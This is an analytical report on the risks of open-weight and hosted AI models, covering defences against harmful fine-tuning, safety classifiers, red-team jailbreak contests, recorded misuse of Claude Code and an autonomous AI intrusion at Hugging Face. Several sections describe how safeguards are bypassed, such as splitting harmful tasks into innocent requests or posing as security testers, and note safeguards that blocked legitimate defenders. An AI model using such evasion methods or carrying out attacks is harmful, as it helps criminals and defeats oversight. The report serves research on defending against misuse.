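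Some researchers try to train models to resist harmful fine-tuning. In a method called TAR, the developer simulates tampering during training and adjusts the weights to make the tampering less effective.

People who design defences against hostile fine-tuning often report that these withstand training on thousands of examples or more. Outside testers break them much sooner. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that the best defences have lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps (updates of the weights) in independent tests.

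Hossain and colleagues found that TAR lowered the worst-case score of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model by 0.12. But the model's general knowledge score had already fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. They themselves also applied seven defences to three models, and none held up against all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

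A few defences did well against a weak attack, limited to 64 steps with 2% harmful examples. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of the model Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 when its settings were carefully chosen. Under a full-strength attack, every defended model in this comparison scored at least 0.82. The defences seem to work mainly against the attacks their designers had in mind, and someone with a copy of the weights can keep trying others.

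### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

If a model's training data excludes dangerous material, an attacker has to train the model on that subject, which should take much more work than removing its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The researchers used a list of terms connected with dangerous biology to flag any document that contained at least two of them. More than 90% of documents passed. For the model with the strictest filtering, they removed every flagged document. For another, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase of training and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

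O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. They had to choose the questions with care, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test. The filtered models scored much lower on this material than the unfiltered one and did as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still showed substantial resistance to relearning the material, and this resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of defences added after training.

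This is probably the best evidence against premise 2, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and a determined attacker could train for longer. Finding the right text to train on might be a bigger obstacle than the computing, though nobody knows how much bigger.

The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them. When O'Brien and colleagues provided a passage containing the answer, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics, stopped the models from using the passage, but no defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can look up the passage gains less from the model anyway. A model that lacks this knowledge may also be worse at finding the right passage, as human novices are,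 but as far as *Open Technical Problems* could establish, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether filtering caused the resistance. They rewrote the weights of two of the published models in an equivalent form, which takes little compute and leaves a model's answers the same but changes how it responds to further training. After this change, the filtered model learned the forbidden material almost as fast as the unfiltered one. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it the slower learner of the two. These runs lasted fewer than 300 updates, so they don't overturn the result of the 10,000-step attack, and Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still be useful. But the runs show that a model that learns slowly in one test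 may learn quickly in another.

Filtering made little visible difference to gpt-oss's ability in biology. OpenAI removed hazardous biology from the model's pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini. *Open Technical Problems* suggests that success depends on how the developer filters, and that filtering works better for removing a whole field of science than a niche topic or a tendency such as rudeness. Hacking may be especially difficult to filter out, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

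Newer methods remove more, and researchers usually test them on ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. One approach deletes individual words and phrases from the training text instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares this approach with unlearning, in which a developer tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. It reports that, in models with 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore medical knowledge after word and phrase filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after whole-document filtering.

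Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter medical documents out of the pretraining data. Once every 50 steps of pretraining, they use some of the removed documents for a step that makes the model worse at predicting them. To make a model with about a billion weights predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, an attacker then needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as after filtering alone. This factor was three for the smallest model and grew with model size.

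The attacker needed about twenty times as many tokens, 2.1 million instead of 0.1 million, but that is still only roughly a hundredth of one percent of the text used in pretraining. It is also far below the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. But the two experiments used models of different sizes and measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical writing, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it knows specialised facts. The number of tokens a model withstood therefore means little without the details of the test.

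### Removing a dangerous ability as a module

Filtering produces one model that knows less. A developer that also wants a knowledgeable version for vetted scientists has to train a second model, at great expense. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the research company AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes a way to get both versions from a single training run. The method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

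GRAM adds small modules to the layers of the network, one set for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology text, the virology module always learns from it, but the shared part of the network learns from only some of these texts. The shared part always learns from general text, sometimes with a random module switched on, so that it works well with or without the modules. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes most of the model's knowledge of virology.

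Roland and colleagues used a method called GRAM to train a model with 800 million weights and a removable module for each of four subjects. The training data was 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module removed, the model did about as poorly on that subject as a model trained without the subject's text, and it was about as resistant to fine-tuning. GRAM produced five versions of the model from one training run, whereas filtering the data took five runs. The developer can switch on any combination of modules. A simpler method, which adds a small adapter for each subject to a finished model, worked equally well with one subject but generally got worse when several adapters ran together.

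Labelling mistakes, which are hard to avoid across billions of documents, also harm GRAM less than they harm filtering. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, the filtered models had as much knowledge of the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model has 85% of the way through its training. For GRAM the figure was 60%, because once a module begins to specialise in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

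The results held in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and removal became more effective as the models grew. But the best models are much larger, and Roland and colleagues haven't tested whether the separation survives the training that turns a model into an assistant. Their attacker had only about half a million tokens, and they expect one with much more text or computing power to recover some of the ability. Subjects that overlap heavily with useful ones may be impossible to separate by any method.

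*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a related method for models that have already been trained. The developer adds new parts to the model, moves the hazardous knowledge into them, and removes those parts before release.

In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei mentioned modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. If it works at full scale, a developer could publish a model without its virology module and offer the complete version to vetted biologists through an API. This would be a stronger safeguard than withholding DialoGPT's decoder was only if the missing module were hard to rebuild, which no test has yet shown.

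### OpenAI's worst-case test

Attackers can alter an open-weight model, so a developer that tests only the version it plans to publish will underestimate the danger. For this reason, OpenAI tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as it could before releasing them in August 2025.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the level OpenAI calls "High" in biology and chemistry or in hacking. For biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The card also examines whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

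OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for giving the answers the trainer wants. After being rewarded for complying with unsafe requests, gpt-oss refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions.

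OpenAI compared the results with its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below "High". For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model.

The altered gpt-oss did substantially better in biology, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally stronger than the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, but on most tests at least one of those three came close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the altered model scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1.

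Training on hacking made little difference. Without hints, every model failed in the simulated computer networks, often because of general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either field, and the company released it.

Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI measured its model against a moving target, using its own framework and without outside oversight. The target moves because marginal risk is judged against a rising baseline, which mainly affects the second of OpenAI's questions. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* acknowledges the problem and advises developers to consider absolute risk as well. A fixed threshold such as "High" avoids the problem, although OpenAI sets that threshold and can change it.

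The test was still much better than asking an unaltered model harmful questions and counting its refusals. But its reassuring result dates from August 2025, and the open models of late 2026 are far stronger than gpt-oss. OpenAI expected that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Safety tests in 2026

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems* identified no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, but according to Petropoulos and colleagues, neither presented a comparable evaluation.

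Some 2026 releases came with substantial testing. Z.AI had outside security partners examine GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the November report on a family of six open models, describes 88 sets of safety questions with more than 16,000 scored answers per model. The models' developers also ran 311 agent tasks, which involved browsing the web, writing code or using files, sometimes under malicious instructions. For comparison, they ran the same tests on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and added GLM-5.2 for the agent tasks.

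These tests show how a model behaves as published, which matters to the many businesses that will use it unmodified. But they can't be used to predict what an attacker could do with the model, because an attacker would start by removing its refusals.

### What people have done with open-weight models

The evidence of actual misuse is strongest for abusive imagery. According to *Open Technical Problems*, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. People also use open models to make sexual images of real adults without their consent, and Kapoor and colleagues found documented victims. Because the images themselves are the harm, investigators can find and count them without records of who ran the model.

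Evidence about hacking is weaker. Researchers have found open-weight language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but the existence of these models doesn't show how many attacks they have assisted, or whether those attacks would have failed without them. Providers of closed models can describe particular hackers because they have records of what those users asked.

For biological weapons, the public evidence consists mostly of tests of what models could do. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that they knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models of any kind.

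Without monitoring, some kinds of misuse are much harder to detect than others. People would notice an attack that killed thousands, though investigators might never learn that a model had helped to plan it. Failed attempts, abandoned plans and routine fraud may leave no trace except on the user's own computer. One would therefore expect far more known cases from closed models than from open ones, even if criminals used both equally.

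Nobody knows how large the hidden part is. Download counts are a poor guide, since gpt-oss-120b alone is downloaded more than 3 million times a month, presumably mostly for ordinary purposes. Even someone who downloads a version without refusals may have a lawful reason. Researchers can sometimes work out from a model's weights which earlier model it came from. This could help police trace the origin of a copy they have seized, but not find one that a criminal has kept private.

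## How providers detect and block misuse, and how often they fail

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can put several safeguards between a user and a harmful answer. Premise 3 depends on how well these safeguards work together. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this approach "defense in depth" and concedes that no safeguard is perfect alone. Anthropic doubts that anyone can rule out jailbreaks, so it aims to make jailbreaking take enough time and resources that it can catch attackers before they use a jailbreak on a large scale.

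### From refusals to shared reports

The first safeguard is the model's own training. A model can refuse harmful requests on any subject its developer covered in training, with no extra computation. But refusals alone stop few people who know how to get around them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model without other protection refused only 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts. Refusals can also weaken from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, without its extra safeguards, the model behind both answered single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

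Classifiers add a check separate from the main model, so an attacker has to get past both. With classifiers, the system Sharma and colleagues tested refused over 95% of the same attempts.

To train these classifiers, the developer writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that doesn't refuse requests then writes example requests and answers for each category. Software translates and rephrases the examples and adds known jailbreak techniques, and the classifier learns to distinguish permitted content from forbidden content. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and retrain the classifier. The classifier that checks answers scores them word by word, so it can stop an answer partway through.

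This first version checked requests and answers separately, and some harmful answers looked harmless without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced it with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. This was safer but took about 50% more compute, so they added a first check that needs much less. This check, called a linear probe, is a simple formula that looks for signs of harmful content in the numbers the main model computes as it writes. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The combined system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the larger type of classifier on everything.

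Classifiers that check one conversation at a time can miss misuse spread over many. A provider that stores its traffic can look for patterns across days and accounts, or search for earlier uses of a jailbreak it has just learned about. Anthropic applies its 30-day storage rule even to business customers who reach Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through another company's platform. It promises not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looks at it. Later analysis happens after the user has received an answer, but it can still lead the provider to the user's account.

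Banning an account limits how many times its user can try to get past the classifiers. Suppose each disguised request has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others. A user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the provider closes the account after ten blocked requests, the chance falls to just under 10%. A new account restarts the count, so the effectiveness of a ban depends on how well the provider can recognise returning users.

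A banned user can also move to a competitor, which won't know their record unless someone shares it. After the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, give it threat reports before publishing them, and share new safeguards so that the government could test them independently. Published reports let other companies look for the same behaviour on their own services, but they can't prevent someone from switching to a downloaded model.

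### The safety margin

A classifier needs a rule about what to block, and in cybersecurity the rule is hard to write because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
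| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, studying logs after an attack | Allow, though some mistakes occur |

The prohibited tasks help attackers far more than defenders. The high-risk ones are routine work for security professionals, and only context distinguishes a hired tester from an attacker. Anthropic also tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model could find. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find it too, so that someone can fix it.

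A classifier gives each request something like a score, and the provider chooses the score at which to block. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold low enough to block many requests it considers probably harmless, and calls this zone the "safety margin". Because only requests that look clearly safe get through, a harmful request that looks slightly safer than it is will probably still be blocked. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any previous launch. It expected this to frustrate users, but did it so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

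The margin was widest in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 launched in June with almost all biology queries blocked. The company feared that a skilled attacker could make weapons work look like ordinary research, and some legitimate research requires dangerous material. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. In August Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut the biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could then interpret lab results and explain symptoms, but requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to Claude Opus 5.

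At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The blogger thezvi defends this rate in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that without such cautious safeguards Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 to the public, and everyone would have used Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. This is a good reply to a programmer who occasionally gets a weaker answer, but less so to a virologist, whose whole job involves topics that trigger the safeguards.

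Better classifiers can reduce false alarms without giving up the margin. Fable 5.1, released in September, is better at hacking than Fable 5, so Anthropic again chose a wide margin. But the new safeguards blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's did. They also let users look for flaws in source code, the readable form of a program, which defenders usually have, but still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers more often have only those.

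### Why most blocked requests are harmless

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a classifier blocks will be harmless, even if the classifier is very accurate. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

If 100 of every million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones will stop 99 harmful requests and miss one. It will also block 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only about 1% of the 10,098 blocked requests will be harmful.

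The classifier is still worth keeping because it stops nearly all the harm. Preventing 99 attempts to make a weapon may justify 9,999 false alarms if blocked users get a slightly worse answer from another model, but preventing 99 mildly offensive poems would not justify them.

The low share of harmful requests matters more when a provider punishes people for being flagged. An honest user who makes 1,000 requests will trigger about ten false alarms, enough to lose their account under the ten-strikes rule above. A provider therefore needs further evidence before it bans anyone, and a second classifier can supply some of it. If the second classifier is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it will confirm 98 of the 99 harmful requests that the first one flagged, but only about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Nearly half of the requests flagged twice are harmful.

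Real classifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier overlapped less in their predictions than two separate classifiers did, which is one reason the pair worked well. They ran the combined system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. At that rate, it would flag 500 of the million requests in the example, and if 99 of those were harmful, about a fifth of the flags would be correct. However, their classifiers covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it is easier to keep the flag rate low for a narrow subject than for all of cybersecurity.

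### The Amazon report and three sizes of jailbreak

How much a successful jailbreak matters depends on what it gets the model to do. Anthropic distinguishes three cases. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that is inside the safety margin or, sometimes, only ambiguously harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one specific dangerous thing. A universal jailbreak works for a whole class of dangerous tasks.

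Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because they in effect give novices a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues argue that people without expertise need reliable scientific advice, since they can't check it themselves, and detailed help with nearly every step of a long process. A jailbreak that works on only one question in ten leaves them stuck at the next step.

Claims of jailbreaks began almost as soon as Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed one and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and for one flaw the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June placed export controls on both new models.

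Anthropic's first statement, which the blogger Simon Willison quoted, called the flaws minor and already known. Over the next two weeks, the company reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. It said that many less capable models could find the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and that every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and none of the hacking ability that sets Mythos apart.

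Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, since its newest products were off the market. But it named the models it had tested, and Amazon took part in the review. The finding also fits the idea of marginal risk, because the jailbreak gave a criminal almost no extra help if Haiku could have provided the same help.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% applies only to this technique and doesn't predict how well the classifier will block the next one. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more.

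If Anthropic's own account is right, the change looks like a poor decision. Users got more false alarms, and attackers lost a kind of help they could still get from weaker models. The best defence of the change is that a breach of the margin reveals a weak spot in the classifiers, and someone might have extended the technique to get more dangerous help. The new classifier was also part of the settlement that brought the model back. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

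### Rating a jailbreak's severity

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works for.
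- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

In the draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, the scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0, whatever its other scores. The Amazon finding, as Anthropic describes it, would presumably get level 0.

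The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, even though the model's behaviour is the same, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

This makes severity depend on what other developers release, so a jailbreak can become less severe without anyone fixing it. That is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But it also means that a provider's record on severe jailbreaks will improve as competitors' models become more dangerous, which would not be an improvement in safety.

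Adding up scores can also understate how serious a narrow jailbreak is. A jailbreak that works only once might still reveal an unknown flaw in software that millions of organisations use, so the draft lets a reviewer raise the level but not lower it.

### How long the safeguards hold out

Developers and governments test safeguards by hiring people to break them, a practice called red-teaming. For the first constitutional classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, no one got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Participants did extract some harmful information, and one found a programming error that let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged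 it.

That prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but it used 23.7% more computing than the model alone. Sharma and colleagues tested this version with automated attacks instead of a new round of attacks by people.

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar contests on four successive designs, using eight questions. They recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

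| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Answers read together with requests | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Probe, then a classifier (final design) | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the final design were as vulnerable as the first, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The final design is probably better than the first, but these numbers can't show that it is better than the two in between. It did withstand attacks for 30 hours before the one that succeeded.

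No contest participant found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but outside experts did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues add that getting past a classifier can make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack they studied and to 49% under another. Because the drop varied so much, they expect attackers to find techniques that reduce the model's performance less.

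Tests from outside the companies show worse results. By late 2025, testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But jailbreaking had become harder. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that made one model answer biological misuse requests. Doing the same with another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new technique. The first attack worked on 98% of requests and the second on 89%.

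Progress was also uneven. The AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that how well a system resisted them depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into its defences. Biology was among the best-protected subjects. Jailbreaks for other kinds of harm were often much easier to find, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Premise 3 may therefore be roughly true of one company's defences against biological weapons but false of another's against fraud.

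Attacks have improved. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

Fable 5 did better in its first tests. An outside contest with rewards produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, according to Anthropic, though the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic also tested its models against an automated attacker, which had up to 400 turns to get help with a simple hacking task. SC Media reports that the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Some tasks were as easy as encrypting files on a remote computer, and Anthropic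 saw no successes on realistic ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

Three outside companies tested Fable 5.1 before its release. Anthropic reports that one of them, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts without getting anything an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on two, both borderline. Anthropic found no sign of a highest-severity jailbreak.

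A time such as seven hours measures how long an expert needs to find an attack. A novice would need far longer, but once someone publishes the attack, others can use it in minutes. The provider can then fix the weakness for everyone, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report. The harm a jailbreak does therefore depends largely on whether the provider or criminals hear of it first. Anthropic now pays for a round-the-clock team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports.

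### Recorded misuse of closed models

Criminals and spies have got substantial help from closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The targets included health-care and emergency services, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

Three months later the company described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few key decisions. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days investigating the extent of the campaign, banning accounts and warning the victims as it did so.

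In both cases refusals failed to stop the misuse, and later analysis detected it after some of the damage was done. Because Anthropic had records, it could still identify the targets, close the accounts and alert others. Both cases predate Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, so they don't show how well those classifiers would have worked.

Two detailed cases can't give a failure rate, because no one knows how many cases went unnoticed. Threat reports include only the misuse that a provider noticed and chose to publish, so a company that searches harder for misuse will seem to have more of it.

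### Harmful tasks made of harmless parts

The spies had broken their work into small tasks that looked innocent and had claimed to be doing legitimate security testing. Better classifiers can't fully solve this problem, because a classifier can assess only the input it receives, and the purpose of a task may not appear in any of its parts. A burglar, for example, could ask how a lock works, how to file metal and when the neighbours go on holiday, and each question would seem ordinary.

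The outside tests of Fable 5.1 give the clearest measurement. Trajectory Labs, one of the companies that ran them, spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to make the model reproduce attacks on publicly known flaws. It reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic found that in one of them the model had identified and fixed a flaw, which the rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that the rules also allow and that left out the target and the overall aim. When the testers stated the aim, the safeguards blocked them.

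Six of the ten sessions produced no working attack. The other four did, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. The testers also had to do a lot of work by hand, and each success was specific to its task. Anthropic expects weaker models would have produced comparable results by themselves.

An attacker who divides a task must know which parts to ask for and how to put them together, which is much of the expertise a novice hopes to get from the model. In that sense, the safeguards did keep the testers from using what makes Fable 5.1 dangerous, its ability to carry out a whole attack. Dividing the task hinders an expert who wants to work faster less, because they can do the planning themselves.

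Stored data can help a provider recognise that the parts of a harmful task belong together, but only if they all pass through its servers. If a second model does the decisive work, the first provider's records contain only the harmless part. Two companies could in principle share records, but this doesn't help if the attacker runs the second model on their own computer. The provider could also widen its safety margin to block more of the parts, but programmers, students and security staff make the same requests every day. To distinguish these users from attackers, the provider has to know something about the person asking.

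## Telling defenders from attackers: verified and tiered access

A provider that knows nothing about its users often can't tell defenders from attackers, because both start by asking the model to find a flaw in a program. Often both then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The defender uses it to check that the flaw is real and urgent. Their work differs only at the end, when the defender writes a repair and the attacker runs the exploit on somebody else's computer. By then the attacker may no longer need the model. Premise 4, that the provider can still let legitimate users through, depends on finding a way around this problem.

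Defenders may need help with attack techniques more than they used to. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that skilled hackers used to be scarce, so attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used crude automated tools on many. AI agents can try tailored attacks on thousands of systems at almost no extra cost, and a criminal can profit even if most of them fail. The paper recommends that defenders attack their own systems first to learn which flaws criminals are likely to use. If the paper is right, a model that repairs programs but won't write exploits gives defenders only part of what they need.

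### What a request can reveal

Before reading a request, a provider can put some odds on its sender being an attacker, based on how common attackers are among its users. Reading the request should change those odds as follows:

odds after reading = odds before × P(request | attacker) / P(request | defender)

The fraction is the probability that an attacker would send such a request divided by the probability that a defender would. It is very large for a request to write ransomware, but it may be close to 1 for a request to find the memory errors in a program. When it is close to 1, reading the request barely changes the odds that the sender is an attacker, however good the classifier is.

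Users can easily lie about what they are doing, as the spies who used Claude Code in 2025 did when they claimed to be security testers. The provider therefore has to find out who is asking, which changes the first factor, the odds before it reads the request.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, safeguards got in the way of a company that was under attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's dataset-processing software, which let the attacker run code on one of its machines. Over a weekend, the attacker collected credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters. An autonomous AI system, which turned out to be OpenAI models under test, carried out the whole attack in many thousands of actions. It reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had tampered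 with the public models.

Responders wanted AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading models behind commercial APIs, but this meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, which the providers' safeguards blocked. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on their own machines. This let them do in hours what would usually take days.

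Hugging Face adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and vetting a capable model that they can run themselves. The company has an interest in this advice, since it hosts such models. But it also gives a second reason, unrelated to refusals, which is that no attacker data and none of the credentials in the log left its systems.

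Verified access might have avoided the lockout. OpenAI and Anthropic both had schemes by then, and OpenAI already listed malware analysis among the uses it allowed verified defenders. Hugging Face doesn't mention joining either scheme. Applying after the break-in would probably have been too late for work that had to be done in hours, since even now Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its most basic level of access within two days. A company therefore has to apply before it knows it will need help.

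The incident raises another problem for the gatekeeper model. The false alarms did limited damage only because the responders could switch to a good open-weight model. If every model that capable were behind an API, the responders would have had to persuade a provider to let them use its model or do the analysis by hand.

### Judging the user as well as the request

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that a model should refuse ambiguous requests by default and let users unlock particular subjects by proving who they are. With help from experts, the provider would sort sensitive material by subject and risk, then decide what proof to require for each category. In pathogen biology, for example, basic knowledge is low risk, while instructions for editing genes with CRISPR might require an identity check, and details of a virus's surface proteins might require a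 biosafety certificate.

Verified access lets approved users get answers that a cautious provider would otherwise refuse. It also lets the provider be stricter with everyone else, because the people with the best reasons to ask can get access through verification. Granting access separately for each subject prevents approval in one field from unlocking another. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, leaves the biology safeguards in place at every level.

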